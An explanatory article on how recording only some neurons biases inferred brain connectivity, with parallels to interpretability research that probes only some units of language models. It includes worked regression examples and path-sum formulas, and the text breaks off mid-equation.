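# Does recording only some neurons bias inferred connectivity, and does probing only some units bias interpretability?

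## What does it mean to measure only part of a network?

A brain circuit is a network of neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, through junctions called synapses. To learn how a circuit works, neuroscientists record its neurons while an animal looks, moves or makes a choice, and then try to infer which neurons influence which others. They almost never record the whole circuit. Measuring some of a network's units and not the rest goes by the name of subsampling. A unit here is any element whose activity someone can measure, and a hidden unit is one that nobody measured. (In machine learning, "hidden unit" often means any unit between a network's input and its output.)

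Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks such as the language models behind chatbots, also tend to look at only a few neurons, or one layer, at a time. Subsampling can mislead neuroscientists about a circuit's connections, so it may mislead interpretability researchers too. Whether it does depends on which units they leave out and what they try to infer from the rest.

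### What a neural recording captures

Neuroscientists record single neurons in two main ways. An electrode probe is a thin needle with many contacts along its length, which pick up the spikes of nearby cells. Software then uses the spikes' shapes to assign them to presumed neurons. Probes time spikes to the millisecond but reach only the cells close to the needle. Calcium imaging reaches many more cells. A microscope films neurons carrying a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. This signal is slow, so individual spikes often blur together.

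Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, inserted two probes of a new design into the brains of mice and recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session. When they discarded channels to mimic the standard design, 285 neurons remained. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, used imaging to record far more, capturing one million neurons almost simultaneously across the mouse cortex. But *Multiregion neuronal activity* gives a rate of about two measurements per second for imaging on that scale, which is far too slow to show which of two neurons fired first.

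*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a million neurons is about 1% of a mouse brain. By that estimate, the 1,139 neurons from the two probes are roughly one in 100,000. Coverage is much better in small animals, where the best recordings capture about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of all neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no animal in which more than 90% of the neurons had been recorded at once.

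Figures like these need care, because covering a volume is easier than recording every neuron in it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, used a newer method that tracks voltage directly, about 200 times a second. Their microscope covered some 85% of the brain's volume; the eye shadowed part of the remainder, and scattered light spoiled the rest. Software outlined between 17,419 and 25,552 putative neurons in each of four fish. The team excluded those whose signals moving blood had corrupted, leaving between 12,935 and 19,039. A fish of about that age has some 78,000 neurons, so the best recording included about a quarter of them.

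The total number of neurons in a dataset can also overstate how many were recorded together. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports activity from an estimated 75,909 neurons, but they come from 14 separate scans over several days. If two neurons never appear in the same scan, nobody can correlate their moment-to-moment activity. Chang and colleagues looked for "Granger-causal" links, pairs in which one neuron's past activity helps to predict the other's activity better than the other's own past does alone. They found more links in one large recording than in four smaller, successive recordings with the same total number of channels, which they simulated by dropping channels. The smaller recordings never captured many of the pairs together. For example, 1,139 neurons make about 648,000 pairs, while 285 neurons, about a quarter as many, make only about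 40,000. Links missed in this way are a gap in coverage and do not show that the links found in the smaller recordings are wrong.

### Wiring, functional connectivity and effective coupling

Three different things can be called a "connection". To tell them apart, suppose an observer wants to know who influences whom in an office but can watch only two employees, Ana and Ben.

The office's wiring is the full list of who messages whom and how much notice each recipient takes. In a brain, the wiring is the synapses and their strengths. Anatomists can map synapses by slicing and imaging a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list complete maps for *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest dense map of mouse tissue covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. These maps contain little of the molecular detail that determines each synapse's strength.

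Functional connectivity is any statistical dependence between the activities of two units, whatever its cause. If Ana and Ben tend to leave early on the same days, they are functionally connected, even if they have never spoken. Perhaps a manager whom the observer cannot see emails them both. That email is common input, a shared source that makes two units vary together without any connection between them.

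Effective coupling is the influence that one measured unit appears to have on another when paths through hidden units are included. Suppose Ana never writes to Ben, but she writes to Carla, who writes to Ben. If someone persuades Ana to leave early, Ben will leave early more often, and an observer who cannot see Carla will draw an arrow from Ana to Ben. If Carla passes on half of Ana's messages and Ben acts on two in five of Carla's, the arrow has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Ana does affect Ben, but it would be a mistake to read the arrow as a direct connection, which here has a strength of zero.

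### Bias and noise

Watching Ana and Ben for ten years instead of a month would show very precisely how often they leave together, but Carla would still be unobserved. The extra data would reduce noise, which is the scatter in an estimate, but not bias, which is the error that remains however much data anyone collects.

Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, describe partial measurement with two probability distributions. The activity of a complete system of $M$ units follows a distribution $P$. An experimenter who records only $N$ of them, with $N$ much smaller than $M$, samples from a different distribution, $Q$, over those $N$ units alone. A longer recording gives a better estimate of $Q$ but does not reduce the difference between $Q$ and $P$.

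Levina and colleagues contrast this with an error that disappears if the recording is long enough. A short recording of a slowly drifting signal understates how much the signal varies, because the signal has not had time to move far from where it started. Recording for longer does not correct the bias caused by missing units. They add that the size of this bias depends on the system, how the units were sampled and the quantity being estimated.

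Subsampling doesn't affect every quantity. The correlation between two recorded neurons, for example, is the same whether or not anyone records a third. But using that correlation to estimate how the two neurons are connected can give the wrong answer.

### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own contribution to the list. After layer $\ell$, the list for each token is

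$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell.$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream, a shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The term $\text{Attn}$ is the output of several attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's. The term $\text{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) is the output of a block of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one position and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

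Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt. Weights thus correspond roughly to synapses, and activations to neural activity. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or one coordinate of the residual stream. Single coordinates are a doubtful choice, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that nothing in the computation singles them out, since one could rotate the axes of the residual stream and preserve everything the model does.

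One standard interpretability tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method in brain imaging. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this does not show that the model uses the information.

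Researchers look for evidence that a network uses a unit's activity by intervening, which means changing that activity and observing the effects. Ablation removes the activity, and patching replaces it with activity from another run of the model. Neuroscientists can intervene in a similar way with light. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) activated chosen neurons in mouse cortex with nearly single-cell precision while recording the effects in other areas. The result of an intervention depends on the rest of the network as well as on the target. For example, Hu and colleagues cite work in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the loss of an attention head.

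A feature is a direction in activation space, or a component that a tool has learned from the activations, that researchers take to represent one concept. They look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A circuit is a subset of a model's units or features, together with the links between them, proposed as the mechanism of a particular behaviour. One well-known circuit consists of attention heads that identify the indirect object of a sentence.

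### Ways of leaving units out

The textbook way to subsample is at random, but even a random sample does not preserve every property of the network. Levina and colleagues note that the number of connections per unit often comes out wrong. For example, if a unit has a hundred connections, someone who samples a tenth of the units will see only about ten of them.

Few experimenters can choose their neurons at random. A probe or microscope samples whatever lies within its reach, so it gives a thorough view of one neighbourhood, which may not resemble the others. Levina and colleagues show this effect in a sandpile model, a grid on which activity spreads in avalanches. Random samples of the grid roughly preserved the distribution of avalanche sizes, but small square windows produced peaks that are absent from the full grid's distribution.

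Instruments and the filters that researchers apply to their output also favour some cells over others. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* compares imaging and electrode recordings from the same five visual areas of the mouse. It uses 41,578 of the 63,521 neurons in the imaging dataset, all of them excitatory. From the electrode recordings, it uses only neurons whose spikes have a certain shape.

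In artificial networks, the selection is more often deliberate. For example, a researcher might score every neuron in a layer by how strongly it responds to French text, then study the top twenty. Those twenty are unusual because they were chosen for their high scores. Some also ranked that high by luck, and their scores will fall on new data. The neurons left out may matter too. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read out information about the task after excluding the individually selective neurons.

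Measuring every unit in a single layer avoids that kind of selection but makes it hard to tell where a computation happens. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information that a probe finds at layer 20 may have been there since layer 3.

Researchers may also study one type of component throughout the network, for example the attention heads but not the MLP neurons. In the brain, some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) recounts earlier work on human cortex in which models that left out the inhibitory neurons substantially overestimated how synchronously the excitatory ones fire. Leaving out MLP neurons would not necessarily cause an error in the same direction, but it also removes a whole class of influences.

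When researchers work with features, their sample is whatever a tool has extracted. They have no complete list to compare it with, so they cannot say what fraction is missing. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

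### Why the units are missing

Neuroscientists record only some neurons because they cannot reach the rest. Each electrode takes up space in the tissue, light scatters, and researchers often cannot record the same cell again. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists ways in which artificial networks are easier to study. Anyone with access to a model can record all of its neurons, without noise, in response to millions of inputs, and can return to the same neurons later. They can also see every connection and its strength. Some networks are small enough to study neuron by neuron. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex.

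Language models are much harder to go through in this way, and having all the numbers is far from understanding them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which keeps every instruction but loses the programmer's variable names and comments. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse. *Understanding Large Language Models* finds that existing explanations usually cover only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

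Interpretability researchers leave units out because they lack the time to study them or a useful way to describe them. This lets them check omissions in a way that neuroscientists rarely can. If they suspect that an omitted layer matters, they can run the same model on the same inputs and examine that layer. They can also hide units on purpose and measure how much their conclusions change. These checks work for neurons, attention heads and coordinates, all of which they can count, but not for features that no tool has found yet.

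## How do unrecorded neurons change the connections one infers?

Leaving a neuron out of a recording can distort the estimated direct connection between two others, although it does not change the correlation between them. To estimate how strongly one neuron drives another, a researcher has to separate that influence from everything else that makes the two vary together, but cannot separate out the effect of a neuron that is missing from the data.

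### Common input

Suppose a hidden neuron, $h$, drives two recorded neurons, A and B, which have no connection to each other. A responds immediately and B responds one time step later:

$$A_t = h_t + a_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = h_t + b_{t+1}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are noise. The sources $h$, $a$ and $b$ each have variance 1 and are independent of one another and from one moment to the next.

A and B each have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Their covariance is 1, because $h$ is all they share. The correlation between A and the next value of B is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$. If a researcher uses linear regression to predict B from A, the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of A, which is also 0.5. The true weight of the connection from A to B is zero, but the researcher could easily read the slope as a weight of 0.5, especially since A's activity comes first.

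A longer recording doesn't remove the bias. The slope's standard error falls from about 0.09 after 100 time steps to about 0.009 after 10,000, but the slope is still centred on 0.5.

Recording $h$ solves the problem. If the researcher predicts B from both A and $h$, the two slopes satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_A \\ w_h \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

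The matrix on the left contains the variances of A and $h$ and their covariance. The numbers on the right are the covariances of A and $h$ with the next value of B. The solution is $w_A = 0$ and $w_h = 1$, which matches the wiring. The correlation between A and B is still 0.5.

Each number in that equation describes a single neuron or a pair. An experimenter could therefore measure A with B in one session, A with $h$ in another and B with $h$ in a third, without ever recording all three at once. Zhang and Takahashi (2026), in *SPIDER*, used this idea to combine recordings. They estimate how each pair of signals covaries at each frequency, put the results from all sessions into one matrix, and only then calculate which signals influence which. They tested the method on a simulated circuit in which one unit drove two others that had no connection. When they analysed the two driven units alone,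 they found a false influence between them, which disappeared when they used the full matrix.

Zhang and Takahashi prove that, with enough data, their method gives the same answer as a simultaneous recording. The proof requires that the statistics of the activity stay the same over time and that every pair of neurons be recorded together in at least one session. When they withheld one of the three pairs and used an algorithm to fill in the missing values, the false influence shrank but did not vanish. They then split a real recording of 59 mouse neurons into three blocks, which left 37% of the matrix missing. The correlation between the estimated influences and those from the complete recording was 0.86 for pairs that still appeared together and 0.26 for the filled-in pairs.

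Covering every pair of neurons with short or sparse sessions also introduces error. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, pooled covariances across sessions in simulated networks of 12 neurons. The error in the recovered weights was 0.094 when each session included all the neurons and 0.307 when each included a third of them, compared with about 0.54 for a chance baseline. Simeon attributes the difference to covariance matrices that are hard to invert reliably, which is mostly a problem of noise. More sessions could reduce this problem, but they could not correct for a neuron that no session includes.

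### Adding up the hidden paths

A hidden neuron can also relay a signal, as Carla passed Ana's messages to Ben. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the combined effect of all such relays in a network.

In their model, neuron $i$ fires at a rate

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_0\,\phi\Big(\mu_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, n_j\Big),$$

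where $n_j$ is the spiking of neuron $j$ and $J_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $i$. The constant $\mu_i$ is a background drive, $\phi$ is a function that converts input into a firing rate, and $\lambda_0$ sets the overall scale. In the full model, each connection has a time course, so that the effect of a spike can rise and fade. The algebra is simpler if $J_{ij}$ stands for the total effect of a spike, summed over time.

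The derivation starts by dividing the input to a recorded neuron $r$ into two parts:

$$\sum_{r'} J_{rr'}\, n_{r'} + \sum_h J_{rh}\, n_h.$$

The first sum runs over recorded neurons and the second over hidden ones. Because $n_h$ is unknown, Brinkman and colleagues replace it with the average activity of the hidden neurons, given the activity of the recorded neurons.

To find that average, they start with the hidden neurons' firing rates when the recorded neurons are silent, then ask how those rates shift when the recorded neurons fire. For small shifts, the change $y_h$ in the rate of hidden neuron $h$ is proportional to the change in its input:

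$$y_h = \gamma_h\Big(\sum_{r'} J_{hr'}\, n_{r'} + \sum_{h'} J_{hh'}\, y_{h'}\Big).$$

The factor $\gamma_h$ is the neuron's gain, or how much its firing rate changes per unit of input. The second sum appears because hidden neurons also affect one another. This is a set of linear equations with the solution

$$y_h = \sum_{h',\,r'} \Gamma_{hh'}\, J_{h'r'}\, n_{r'}, \qquad \Gamma = (I - V)^{-1}\gamma, \qquad V_{hh'} = \gamma_h J_{hh'},$$

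in which $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the gains. $\Gamma_{hh'}$ is the response of hidden neuron $h$ to a nudge given to hidden neuron $h'$, including any effects that travel through the rest of the hidden network.

Substituting this into the input of neuron $r$ leaves an expression that contains only recorded neurons. The number that multiplies $n_{r'}$ is the effective coupling:

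$$J^{\text{eff}}_{rr'} = J_{rr'} + \sum_{h,h'} J_{rh}\,\Gamma_{hh'}\,J_{h'r'}.$$

Provided the hidden neurons do not affect one another too strongly, $(I-V)^{-1}$ equals $I + V + V^2 + \dots$, which gives

$$J^{\text{eff}}_{rr'} = J_{rr'} + \sum_h J_{rh}\gamma_h J_{hr'} + \sum_{h,h'} J_{rh}\gamma_h J_{hh'}\gamma_{h'} J_{h'r'} + \dots$$

The effective coupling is therefore the true weight plus a contribution from every path that leads from $r'$ to $r$ through hidden neurons alone. A path's contribution is the product of the weights of its links and the gains of the hidden neurons along it. Ana's arrow to Ben, with a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, came from a path through one hidden person with a gain of 1.

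Common input contributes nothing to this sum. In the earlier example, A sends no signal to $h$, so no path runs from A to B and their effective coupling is zero. The 0.5 from the regression is a separate error. In the model of Brinkman and colleagues, hidden neurons that drive several recorded neurons add correlated noise to the recorded neurons' inputs, and the path formula leaves this noise out. They warn that if researchers also leave it out when fitting a model to data, its effects may end up in the estimated couplings. The path formula gives the couplings that a perfect method of inference would find.

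The formula also depends on a mean-field approximation, which assumes that each neuron responds to the average activity of the others and that fluctuations around that average are small enough to ignore. Brinkman and colleagues expect this to work in large, well-connected networks that are not close to a sudden change in behaviour. They also assume a constant background drive and keep only the part of the hidden neurons' response that is proportional to their input. The hidden neurons must also settle into steady firing without the recorded ones. If nearly all the hidden neurons were excitatory, for example, their activity might grow out of control without the recorded inhibitory neurons, and the formula would need modifying.

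### A synapse with the wrong sign

Three neurons are enough to show how misleading an effective coupling can be. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 through a synapse of weight 0.5. It also excites neuron 3 with a weight of 0.8, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a weight of −0.9. If neuron 3 is hidden and has a gain of 1, the effective coupling from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is

$$0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 \times (-0.9) = 0.5 - 0.72 = -0.22.$$

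An experimenter would correctly see that neuron 1's overall effect is to suppress neuron 2, but might well wrongly conclude that the synapse between them is inhibitory. Activating neuron 1 artificially would not reveal the mistake, because the signal would still take both routes.

A small change to the hidden neuron gives a different answer again. Neurons are usually less likely to fire just after a spike, and the model represents this as a negative connection from a neuron to itself. Suppose neuron 3 has a self-coupling of −0.5. Its response to any input then includes the effect of the input, the effect of its own reaction to that, and so on:

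$$1 - 0.5 + 0.25 - \dots = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The hidden path now contributes −0.72 × 2/3 = −0.48, and the total is +0.02. With realistic amounts of data, this would probably look like no connection, even though the direct synapse still has a weight of 0.5.

Neuron 1 can still affect neuron 2 when the total is close to zero. The direct signal arrives first and briefly makes neuron 2 more likely to fire. The inhibition takes the longer route and then makes it less likely to. Brinkman and colleagues found this pattern in their version of the circuit, and it resembles what Pouille and Scanziani had measured in real neurons. The brief window before the inhibition arrives may help neurons time their spikes precisely. A researcher who estimates the full time course would see both phases but might attribute them to a single, unusual synapse.

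Only the inferred coupling from neuron 1 to neuron 2 changes in this circuit. Neuron 2 does not connect to neuron 3, so it has no hidden path to neuron 1, and the inferred coupling from neuron 2 to neuron 1 is correctly zero.

### Different circuits with the same couplings

One can use the path formula to calculate effective couplings from the wiring, but recovering the wiring from the couplings is much harder because many circuits produce the same couplings.

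An effective coupling of 0.02 could come from a very weak synapse and no hidden neurons. It could also come from the three-neuron circuit with self-coupling. A further possibility is to remove the self-coupling and add another hidden neuron, neuron 4, which neuron 1 excites with a weight of 2/3 and which inhibits neuron 3 with a weight of −0.4. If its gain is also 1, the path from neuron 1 through neurons 4 and 3 to neuron 2 contributes

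$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-0.4) \times (-0.9) = 0.24,$$

and the total is again 0.5 − 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.02.

Timing may not tell these circuits apart either. Brinkman and colleagues tuned a three-neuron and a four-neuron circuit of this kind so that the time courses of their effective couplings, and not only the totals, were nearly the same. They caution that detecting the small remaining differences may require an impractical amount of data.

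Some researchers have also tried to infer the hidden neurons. Brinkman and colleagues discuss two attempts, both using simple models with two-state units. When there were fewer hidden units than observed ones, these attempts recovered the connections among observed units, and between observed and hidden units, reasonably well. Connections between pairs of hidden units were difficult to infer, and the researchers set them to zero to keep their algorithms stable. Brinkman and colleagues conclude that reconstructing the hidden network will be nearly impossible when hidden neurons vastly outnumber recorded ones, as they do in most experiments.

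They are more hopeful about inferring general properties of the hidden network, such as the distribution of its weights, or at least ruling some networks out. For example, signals in a purely feedforward network travel only from earlier layers to later ones, even along hidden paths, so failing to record some neurons cannot create an apparent connection from a later layer to an earlier one. But if the network has even one feedback link and the experimenter records few of its neurons, the effective couplings can run in every direction.

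For some purposes, the effective coupling may be more useful than the wiring. Many brain circuits contain principal neurons, which send the circuit's output to the rest of the brain, and local interneurons, which send signals only within the circuit. The principal neurons often influence one another only through these interneurons. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that the circuit's function may depend on the principal neurons' overall effects on one another, which several arrangements of interneurons could produce. Someone could use −0.22 as it stands to predict what happens when neuron 1 fires, but would need the separate paths to predict the effect of a drug that blocks neuron 3.

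### How large the distortion is

In a large network, a vast number of paths through unrecorded neurons connect any two recorded neurons. Whether these paths change the inferred connections depends on how strong the individual connections are.

Suppose weights are random, with mean zero and typical size $w$, and every neuron has gain $\gamma$. Between two recorded neurons, there is one possible path through each of the $N_{\text{hid}}$ hidden neurons, and each path contributes about $\gamma w^2$ in size. The contributions have random signs, so they largely cancel, and the size of their sum grows only as the square root of their number. The sum is therefore about $\gamma w^2\sqrt{N_{\text{hid}}}$, which is $\gamma w\sqrt{N_{\text{hid}}}$ times the typical direct weight.

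Theorists use two rules for how weights shrink as a network of $N$ neurons grows. If weights are proportional to $1/N$, the distortion from unrecorded neurons is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and becomes negligible in a large network. If weights are proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the distortion does not shrink as the network grows.

Brinkman and colleagues confirmed this in model networks of 1,000 neurons, in which each neuron received direct input from about a fifth of the others. They calculated the effective couplings among randomly chosen subsets of neurons and compared them with the true weights. With $1/N$ weights, the differences were nearly negligible. With $1/\sqrt{N}$ weights, the differences reached about half the typical size of the true weights when few neurons were recorded and the connections were as strong as they could be without making the network unstable. The results were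 similar when each neuron was either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and when most connections were between neighbours.

For random networks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ weights, they also derived an approximation that includes slightly longer paths:

$$\frac{\sigma[J^{\text{eff}} - J]}{\sigma[J]} \approx g\sqrt{1-f}\,\Big(1 + \tfrac{3}{2}\,g^2(1-f)\Big).$$

The left side is the relative deviation: the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the true weights, with absent connections counted as zeros. The recorded fraction is $f$. The combined coupling, $g = \lambda_0 J_0 e^{\mu_0}$, multiplies the strength of the weights, $J_0$, by the approximate gain of a neuron with background drive $\mu_0$. In the simulations, $g$ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.37. The formula gives these values:

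| Fraction recorded | $g$ = 0.09 | $g$ = 0.30 | $g$ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 34% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% | 32% | 42% |
| 25% | 8% | 29% | 37% |
| 50% | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 12% |

Going from recording 1% of the neurons to 10% barely helps, because most of the network is still hidden. The absolute number of neurons has no effect, so recording 10,000 neurons out of a million leaves the same relative deviation as recording 10 out of 1,000. The formula omits the longest paths, so it underestimates the deviation when coupling is strong and few neurons are recorded. This is why the simulations reached about 50% where the formula gives 44%.

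If each neuron again had connections from a fifth of the others, $1/N$ weights with a combined coupling of 0.30 would produce a deviation of at most about 2% in a network of 1,000 neurons and 0.07% in a network of a million. The size of the deviation therefore depends heavily on which rule real brains follow. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments on cultured neural tissue that fit $1/\sqrt{N}$ better than $1/N$, which is a reason to take the larger figures seriously. But the table doesn't predict the deviation in any particular recording, because the model assumes random weights and a random sample of recorded neurons. A probe records neighbouring neurons, which may share many more inputs and paths than two neurons chosen at random.

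Hidden paths also make unconnected neurons appear connected. Brinkman and colleagues examined three neurons from one of their networks of 1,000. Four of the six possible connections between them were real. Three of these looked much the same in the effective couplings, but the fourth, which was purely excitatory, appeared to excite its target briefly and then inhibit it. The two absent connections also acquired effective couplings, and each neuron acquired one to itself. An effective coupling is exactly zero only if no hidden path leads from one neuron to the other. In a large random network there is almost always such a path, so a sparsely connected network appears densely connected.

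Most of these false connections are weak. With $g$ = 0.30 and 1% of neurons recorded, the typical error is 34% of the spread of all the weights, including zeros. When only a fifth of possible connections exist, the spread of the real ones is about 2.2 times that of all the weights, so a typical false connection is about 15% as strong as a typical real one. Ignoring weak couplings would discard most of the false connections, along with any real ones that were weak or partly cancelled by hidden paths.

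### Fitting couplings to data

The discussion of hidden paths so far has assumed that researchers can measure effective couplings perfectly. In practice, they estimate the couplings by fitting a model to recorded activity, and common input can also distort these estimates.

Dunn and Battistin (2016), in *The appropriateness of ignorance in the inverse kinetic Ising model*, studied the effect of unrecorded units using a model in which each unit is on or off at every time step, and the probability that it is on depends on the states of the other units one step earlier. They compared the couplings inferred from some of the units with those inferred from the whole network, and divided the difference into systematic and non-systematic errors.

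The systematic error makes all the inferred couplings too small by roughly the same factor. Input from hidden units often pushes a recorded unit close to its maximum or minimum response, where it is less sensitive to other input. A fit that leaves out the hidden units treats this reduced sensitivity as weaker connections. The relative strengths of the couplings stay roughly the same, and Dunn and Battistin could largely correct the scale by assuming that the hidden units were statistically similar to the recorded ones. The correction requires an estimate of the number of hidden units.

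The non-systematic error is different for each pair and has no such simple remedy. In their notation it is

$$\Gamma = J_{s\sigma}\, C_{\sigma s}\, C_{ss}^{-1},$$

where $s$ stands for the recorded units and $\sigma$ for the hidden ones. (This $\Gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the path formula.) $J_{s\sigma}$ contains the weights from hidden to recorded units, and $C_{\sigma s}C_{ss}^{-1}$ measures how well the recorded units' activity predicts the hidden units' activity. In the example with A, B and $h$, the weight from $h$ to B is 1 and the slope for predicting $h$ from A is 1/2. Their product is 0.5, exactly the false connection that the regression produced. If the hidden units have no connections to the recorded ones, this error is zero, even if the two groups vary together.

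Relayed signals have little effect in this model. A signal takes one time step to cross each link, and the fit uses only activity from the previous step, so a signal relayed through a hidden unit arrives too late to be mistaken for a direct connection. Distortion from relays therefore depends partly on how long the time steps in the analysis are relative to the speed of the circuit. In a slow calcium recording, a signal can cross several synapses between measurements, so relayed signals can look like direct connections.

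Dunn and Battistin used weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and varied their strength, $J_0$. For weak coupling with most units hidden, they estimate that the non-systematic error is about $J_0^2$ times the typical weight, or 1% of it at $J_0$ = 0.1. At $J_0$ = 0.5, the simulated error no longer matched this estimate. Correcting the scale of the couplings still helped, in some cases nearly halving the overall error. It stopped helping only when coupling was strong ($J_0$ = 1) and most units were hidden.

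They also found that, with $J_0$ = 0.5 and a fifth of the units recorded, the error from subsampling exceeded the error from limited data before 100,000 time steps. Beyond that point, more data brought the estimates closer to the wrong values. When the whole network was recorded, the error kept falling towards zero.

A more basic difficulty is that, when many neurons are hidden, a map of inferred connections may contain little that a map of correlations does not, even though it looks like a wiring diagram. In *Statistically inferred neuronal connections in subsampled neural networks*, Liang and Brinkman (2024) simulated networks of a standard model neuron that adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires stochastically. They inferred connections by maximum likelihood, choosing the couplings that made the recorded spikes most probable, and allowed spikes to affect only later activity.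 Covariances have no such restriction, since the activity of two neurons can be related whichever fires first. Yet with many neurons hidden, the inferred connections correlated strongly with the covariances and could reflect relationships that were not causal. This happened in random networks and in networks with balanced excitation and inhibition.

The same happened when the neurons were weakly coupled. Weak coupling makes hidden paths less important, as the earlier calculations showed, but a fit can still miss the true connections because limited data or a poorly matched model can skew the estimates, even when every neuron is recorded.

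The worm *C. elegans* should be one of the easier cases because it has only 302 neurons. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) used a method that allows for nonlinear dynamics to infer connections from recordings of 21 worms. They prove that when some neurons are hidden, their estimate equals the value for the true connections among the observed neurons plus a bias term. The bias vanishes if the hidden and observed neurons' activities are independent given the past. A shared input that arrives at the same moment, like the one from $h$, violates that condition.

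Kinger and colleagues could reliably identify 189 neurons in the worm's head and 42 in its tail, about three-quarters of the total, although each recording captured a different subset. They argue that this coverage substantially reduces the bias, and that they can pool the recordings because worms have similar wiring. They do not measure the remaining bias. For a rough comparison, the random-network formula gives a deviation of about 15% with three-quarters of the neurons recorded and a combined coupling of 0.30. A worm's nervous system is small and far from random, so the real deviation could be quite different.

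## How well does inference do where the true wiring is known?

Theory predicts how far hidden neurons should push inferred connections away from the real ones, but measuring the error requires knowing the real connections from an independent source. In a simulation, the researcher chose them. In cultured neurons, an electrode attached to one cell can record the currents arriving through its synapses. Anatomists have also used electron microscopes to map the wiring of a few small nervous systems and pieces of larger ones.

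Inferred connections are rarely checked against known wiring. *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains* (2024) reviews studies that used generalized linear models, which are regressions that predict each neuron's spikes from the recent spikes of the other recorded neurons. Few of these studies compared their results with actual synapses. One that did found connections consistent with the known physiology of the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls a crustacean's stomach. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that human brain networks estimated from scans have no ground truth for comparison.

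### False connections in complete recordings

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete studied how well inference works when no neurons are hidden. They simulated a ring of neurons in which each neuron's weights to the others followed the same "Mexican hat" profile, with a peak for near neighbours surrounded by a trough. They scaled all the weights by a single number, so they could strengthen the connections without changing their pattern. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes three settings: weak connections, as in a sensory circuit; medium ones, which amplify sensory input; and strong ones, as in a memory circuit.

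With strong connections, the network produced organised patterns of activity. A wide range of algorithms then wrongly inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected, even with unlimited data from every cell.

A good algorithm should avoid such errors by "explaining away" a correlation, which means attributing it to its real source. In the earlier example, the false connection from A to B disappeared in this way once the regression included $h$. Das and Fiete found that explaining away fails when the algorithm's model of the neurons differs from their real dynamics, and they consider such a mismatch inevitable outside simulations.

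A change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose $h$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and A and B respond only to the highest:

$$A_t = g(h_t) + a_t, \qquad B_{t+1} = g(h_t) + b_{t+1},$$

where $g(2) = 3$ and $g(0) = g(1) = 0$. The noise terms $a$ and $b$ are independent and have variance 0.5. A researcher records all three neurons but fits a linear regression, which assumes that B's response is proportional to $h$. The slopes satisfy

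$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_A \\ w_h \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

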